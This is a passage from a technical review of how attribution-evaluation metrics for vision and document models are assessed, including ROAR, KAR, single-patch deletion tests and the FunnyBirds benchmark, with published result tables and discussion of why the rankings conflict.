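Methods that score well can also produce very different explanations. For LayoutLMv3 classifying pages from the RVL-CDIP data set, Saifullah and colleagues measured what share of the top 10% of features were parts of the image. The share was 83% for raw attention, 59% for Occlusion and 18% for Integrated Gradients. They rate these three methods highest overall, yet the results differ widely on whether the model relies mainly on the page's image or its text. Raw attention cannot assign importance to a word's position or layout in this model,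 which explains some of the difference but not the gap between Occlusion and Integrated Gradients.

### Finding the cause of a conflict

The three studies differ in too many ways at once for anyone to tell why they disagree about MoRF and LeRF:

| | Gevaert and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Saifullah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the correlations compare | Rankings of images | Rankings of methods | Rankings of methods |
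| Features removed | Pixels, or segments for some metrics | Pixels | Words and image patches |
| Length of the run | Up to 15% of the pixels for deletion | Most of the image | All features |
| Model output | Logit | Accuracy | Probability |
| MoRF and LeRF | Strong negative correlation, with an unclear sign | No strong agreement in nine cases | Strong agreement between AOPC and sufficiency |

Changing one thing at a time would help explain why MoRF and LeRF conflict on the maps of Duan and colleagues. One could first average each map within patches and leave everything else unchanged. If the two metrics then agreed, the texture of the maps would be the main cause of their conflict. If they didn't, one could replace accuracy with the probability of the original class, and then try another fill for the removed pixels. These tests would require more runs of the classifiers but no new attribution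 maps.

Even a complete set of such experiments would not show which metric is right, and neither would agreement among most of the metrics. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Tomsett and colleagues, an edge detector, which does not use the network, got one of the best LeRF scores with both fills. Ten slightly different versions of LeRF in one benchmark would probably have agreed closely in scoring it as a faithful explanation of the network.

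Gevaert and colleagues compared every method with random maps and mention an edge detector as a stricter alternative, which they left for later work. For documents, a similar control could highlight the rarest words on the page without using the model. Such a control is easy to add. If a metric ranks it near the top, the metric has a problem, but a metric that ranks it last may still put the real attribution methods in the wrong order.

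## Tests with a known or controlled answer

An edge detector can expose a bad metric because its maps contain no information about the network and should score badly. Researchers can also test a metric by altering a real attribution map in a way that cannot add information about the network. If the score improves, something other than added information must have raised it.

### Blurring a map

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* applies this test to ROAR and ROAD. It relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which states that processing a signal cannot increase what the signal reveals about its source. Let $Z$ stand for the network and attribution method that produced a map, $A$ for the map and $\tilde{A}$ for the processed map. For a given input $X$,

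$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

provided that the processing uses only the map, and not the image, the label or the network.

A two-pixel example shows that the ROAR score can nevertheless improve. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the first pixel is the label. Half the maps rank the first pixel higher and half rank the second higher, depending on $Z$. ROAR sets the higher-ranked pixel to 0, so half the images keep the first pixel, and the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If every map is then processed so that the first pixel always ranks higher, the maps are identical and contain no information about $Z$. But ROAR now always removes the label, and accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible score. Processing that always ranked the second pixel higher would have destroyed as much information and produced the worst possible score. The example therefore shows only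 that a better ROAR score need not mean a more informative map.

The study applied two filters to nine kinds of map, some of them controls. One was a slight Gaussian blur, and the other, a maximum filter, replaced each value with the largest in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. The data sets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). Each map was tested on each data set at three removal levels, from 10% to 50% of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons per filter. Blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. The maximum filter improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was the main exception, probably because its maps are so coarse that a slight blur hardly changes them.

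The shape of the holes seems to be the reason. On CUB-200, the study also removed pixels without using any attribution method, either scattered at random or in a single random rectangle. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

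Neither choice of pixels depends on the network, yet the rectangle gets a far better ROAR score. If these shapes were instead the *lowest*-ranked pixels of two uninformative maps, each would give the same accuracy under LeRF as it did under ROAR. High accuracy is good under LeRF, so the scattered map would win. The shape of the removed area can therefore reverse a ranking even when neither map contains information about the network.

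The study measured blurriness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a mask. Across the unprocessed maps, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 85% of the variance in ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10, 90% to 95% on SVHN and 90% to 92% on CUB-200. Blurrier masks tended to have lower accuracy, which is a better score under ROAR.

However, a map with less information can still be more accurate. Averaging several noisy measurements, for example, loses information but usually gives a better estimate. If gradient maps contain a lot of pixel-level noise, blurring them may improve their ranking of regions, and a good metric should then give them a better score. The blur experiment alone therefore doesn't prove that ROAR is wrong. The random rectangles are stronger evidence because they contain no signal for blurring to recover.

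### Removing one patch at random

If the shape of the removed region causes so much trouble, an evaluator can stop the attribution map from choosing it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, do this with the in-domain single-deletion score:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches. Train an existing network further on ordinary images, half of which have one randomly chosen patch set to zero.
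2. For each test image, remove every patch in turn and record the drop in the logit of the correct class.
3. Add up the attributions within each patch.
4. Compute Spearman's $\rho$ between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over the images.

A score of 1 means that the map always ranks the patches by their measured effects. The choice of which patch to remove does not depend on the image, so the patch's position cannot reveal the class, and the mask information in the identity of Rong and colleagues is zero. Training and testing also use the same mix of intact and altered images, so images with a missing patch are not outside the network's training distribution. Unlike ROAR, the test needs only one altered network for all attribution methods.

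Hesse and colleagues scored 19 methods on an ImageNet ResNet-50. For comparison, they ran the single-patch test on the original network, as well as an ordinary incremental test that removes more and more of the image. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | One patch, trained for it | One patch, original network | Incremental, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
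| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Saliency | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, without signs | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.264 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The uniform baseline beat the zero baseline even though the test used zero as its fill. Kakati and Puhan also found that matching the baseline to the fill does not always help on a deep network.

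The extra training changed the ranking less than the choice of test did. Over all 19 methods, the single-patch rankings on the original and retrained networks have a correlation of 0.89. On the original network, the single-patch and incremental rankings have a correlation of 0.64, calculated from the published scores. The correlation falls to 0.37 between the incremental test and the single-patch test on the retrained network. Most of the conflict in this comparison therefore seems to come from removing many patches rather than one.

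The two kinds of test also differ on whether keeping the signs of attributions helps. Dropping the signs of Integrated Gradients raised its incremental score but lowered its single-patch scores. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the maps after each step of the incremental test, the signed maps of gradient times input and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored highest there too. They suggest that signs matter more when the altered image is close to the one the map describes.

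BagNet-33 shows that the test can give a high score when a good explanation is available. This network evaluates small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence, so its own explanation should nearly match the effect of removing a patch. That explanation scored 0.797, far above any method applied to the ResNet-50.

The rankings were very stable. Five rounds of training with different random seeds gave correlations of at least 0.996. Replacing the zero fill with random values gave 0.99, and replacing it with blur gave 0.96. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings on a fixed network changed a lot with the fill, but here the network was trained on each fill before the test, which probably explains much of the difference. Changing the number of patches from 16 to 4 or 64 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90, although with 64 patches most scores lay between 0 and 0.06. All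 five training rounds started from the same pre-trained network, so they do not show how much the ranking would change for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

### What one missing patch cannot show

Stable rankings can still be incomplete. In the film review, "boring" is the only word whose removal alone changes the score. A map that assigns zero to the synonyms "awful" and "dreadful" therefore gets a perfect $\rho$ of 1, and so do Shapley values. A map that ranks both synonyms above "boring" gets −1, even though removing both synonyms together would lower the score more than removing "boring" does.

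The same can happen in a photograph with two dogs in different patches. If either dog is enough for the prediction, removing one patch has little effect, so both score as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that any explanation has to simplify the network, and that no single level of simplification is correct. The score tests one simplification, in which each patch has a separate effect.

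### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can remove an object from a computer-generated image more naturally, by drawing the scene again without it. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They trained networks on 50,000 images and tested the explanations on 500 more. Removing a wing leaves no grey hole, and the new image still resembles the training images, which include birds with missing parts.

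They used several scores, all from 0 to 1 with higher being better:

- The preservation check keeps only the parts that the explanation marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same.
- The deletion check removes those parts and counts how often the prediction changes.
- The single-deletion score compares the attributions of the parts with the effect of removing each one. It rescales Spearman's $\rho$, so 0.5 means no relation.
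- Target sensitivity tests whether maps for two other species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each.

Further scores measure whether the marked parts include enough to identify the species, and whether the explanation also marks unimportant ones. The overall score averages completeness (which combines these two with the preservation and deletion checks), single deletion and target sensitivity. These are some of the results for a vision transformer:

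| Method | Preservation | Deletion | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients without signs | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Integrated Gradients has the best overall score of the five, but it comes third on single deletion. Taking the absolute value of its scores makes it the best on preservation and deletion but worse on target sensitivity, probably because negative scores help show which parts do not belong to a species.

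The preservation and deletion checks rank these five methods identically on all three networks (a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer), even though keeping and removing features often give conflicting rankings on photographs. But part of the agreement comes from how the checks are designed, because both become easier to pass as an explanation marks more parts, and marking all five parts would pass both. Comparing explanations that mark the same number of parts would be a better test of whether clean removal resolves the conflict.

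Single deletion agrees much less with preservation. The correlation between their rankings of the five methods, calculated from the published scores, is 0.5 on the VGG-16, 0 on the ResNet-50 and 0.1 on the transformer. A likely reason is that the parts are redundant. The 50 species use only a small fraction of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird, and removing just one may have little effect.

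The overall ranking also depends on the network. Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients on VGG-16 (0.86 against 0.85) but scored lower on ResNet-50 (0.69 against 0.81). On average, Integrated Gradients did best among the methods that work on all three networks. BagNet had the highest score of all, 0.90.

An average can also hide what a method does well. LIME scored 0.86 to 0.91 on completeness but about 0.3 overall. Here it only marks regions as important or unimportant, so it received zero for single deletion and target sensitivity, which need graded scores. *FunnyBirds* itself questions whether a single number is enough to compare methods.

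### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* examines why ROAR so often scores established methods below a random choice of pixels. The paper's main explanation is that ROAR leaves pixels with negative attributions in place, and the retrained network can use them.

For example, suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and birds. Collars appear in 40 of the cat photographs, 70 of the dog photographs and none of the bird photographs. The network treats a collar as evidence for "dog" over "cat", so the collar gets a positive score in dog photographs and a negative one in cat photographs. Before anything is removed, knowing whether a photograph contains a collar gives only 0.002 bits of information about whether it shows a cat. ROAR then removes the collars from the dog photographs but leaves them in the cat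 photographs. Collars now appear only in cat photographs, and the information rises to 0.24 bits. This too is a form of class leakage, because the collar became informative only through the choice of what to remove.

The study presents a theorem that the information always rises in such cases, but its proof uses an approximation that holds only for small changes. If collars appear in 6 cat photographs and 99 dog photographs, the information falls from 0.16 to 0.03 bits, because the collar had mainly helped to rule out cats. So negative attributions can distort ROAR, but don't always.

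Even a correct attribution map may give part of the cat a negative score. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and start with equal logits, a patch of fur that raises the cat logit by 1 and the dog logit by 2 lowers the probability of "cat" from 50% to 27%. The patch's contribution to that probability is negative, although its contribution to the cat logit is positive.

The proposed remedy is the older KAR test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels. Hooker and colleagues had found that KAR separated the methods poorly, but according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, their comparison made ROAR look better than it was by mixing signed maps with squared ones, which have no negative scores and so avoid the problem.

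The study compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10. These are the accuracies of fully retrained networks given only 10% of the pixels. A better attribution method gives lower accuracy under ROAR and higher accuracy under KAR.

| Method | Digits, ROAR | Digits, KAR | CIFAR-10, ROAR | CIFAR-10, KAR | STL-10, ROAR | STL-10, KAR |
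|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Plain gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 74.1% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

KAR always ranks Integrated Gradients first, SmoothGrad second and plain gradients third. ROAR puts all three below random and ranks them differently on each data set. The study treats KAR's ranking as evidence for KAR because theory predicts that order. But judging a metric by whether it produces the expected winner assumes part of what the metric is supposed to test. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because its baseline was the same as the fill.

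KAR does not remove leakage through the mask either. On CIFAR-10, a network given only SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels reached 83.5%, and one given only its bottom 10% reached 84.2%. SmoothGrad's good KAR score is therefore weak evidence that it put the right pixels at the top. An appendix to the study suggests this comparison because the top-ranked pixels should be more useful than the bottom-ranked ones. This holds on all three data sets only for Integrated Gradients.

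### Do the rankings agree without retraining?

Full retraining produces a new network, so the study also tried smaller updates. One version continues training the whole original network on images with only the top-ranked pixels, and another updates only the last layer. The last-layer version uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves most of the original network unchanged.

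With 90% of the pixels removed, all three versions ranked the three methods in the same order on every data set, although plain gradients and SmoothGrad nearly tied on STL-10 under both smaller updates. The study did not test a network with no update, so it leaves open whether KAR rankings agree with those from an unchanged network. Rong and colleagues had found that rankings with and without retraining agreed closely when they used their linear fill, but hardly at all when they used a constant one.

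The two removal orders still conflict after these changes. On ImageNet, the study compared six methods with the last-layer update, using one test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and another that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. With 40% of the pixels removed, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.37 on a ResNet-50 and −0.03 on a Swin Transformer. On the transformer, SmoothGrad ranks last in the test that keeps top-ranked pixels but first in the other. With 90% removed, it rises to second place in the test that keeps top-ranked pixels.

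Part of this conflict may arise because only the first test uses the signs of the scores. For a plain gradient or SmoothGrad, a negative score means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, not that the pixel as it stands counts against the class. Keeping only the highest signed scores therefore discards pixels that these methods mark as highly influential. Running both tests with absolute values would show how much of the conflict remains.

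Integrated Gradients also failed on the Swin Transformer, where both of its accuracy curves stayed close to those for random removal. The study suggests that gradients along most of its path were nearly flat, or that interactions between features cancelled out. For example, for $f = (x_1-x_2)^2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone changes the output. This explanation is plausible, but it shows how hard it is to validate a metric by an expected ranking, because the study counts the result in the metric's favour when Integrated Gradients comes first and otherwise looks for a fault in Integrated Gradients.

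### Which methods do the tests favour?

The single-patch test, *FunnyBirds* and the last-layer tests all rank some version of Integrated Gradients at or near the top, but the version differs. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scores better in the single-patch test with a uniform baseline and poorly when combined with SmoothGrad. On the same data set and architecture, the last-layer tests rank the SmoothGrad version first. The area between its keep and remove curves is 30.1, compared with 21.5 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

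Unfamiliar inputs do not obviously explain this conflict, because both tests train the network, or at least its last layer, on altered images. The number of removed pixels seems more relevant. The smoothed version also scored higher in the incremental test that Hesse and colleagues ran on an unaltered network, but lower in both of their single-patch tests. Smoothing may help when many pixels are removed because it makes the holes more compact, as blurring does under ROAR. In the single-patch test, adding up the attributions within each patch already averages out pixel noise, so there is less noise for smoothing to remove, though this does not explain why smoothing lowers the score.

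One could test this by averaging each map within patches before running the last-layer tests. If the smoothed version lost its lead, the texture of the maps would be the likely cause of the conflict. If it kept its lead, the difference between removing one patch and removing many would be a better explanation. The test should use the same maps for both metrics, because the two studies may also have used different amounts of noise for smoothing.

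### From altered networks and artificial birds to ordinary models

The extra training in the single-patch test changes how the network responds to missing patches, which is what the test measures. With the most damaging patch removed from each image, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. By other measures, the network changed only slightly. Accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

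There are two possible reasons for the improvement. The network may have stopped reacting to the blank patch as an unfamiliar object, in which case the test shows more clearly what the original network used. Or it may have learned to rely on other parts of the image when one is missing, in which case the measured effects describe a new strategy. The correlation of 0.89 suggests that the broad ranking depends little on which explanation is right, but the order of methods with similar scores could depend on it.

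Results on artificial birds carry over less well to photographs. When Hesse and colleagues scored the same 19 methods with the single-deletion test from *FunnyBirds*, the ranking correlated at 0.67 with their ImageNet ranking. RISE came second on the birds and seventh on the photographs. Integrated Gradients scored better with a zero baseline than with a uniform one on the birds, but worse on the photographs. The artificial images have simple backgrounds and small, clearly separate parts, which may also put coarse methods such as Grad-CAM at a disadvantage.

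If a developer trains a network with missing patches before releasing it, the test no longer needs an altered copy. For the ResNet-50, this training took about seven hours and did not reduce accuracy on intact images. The single-patch score would then describe the network people use, although it would still miss features that matter only in combination.
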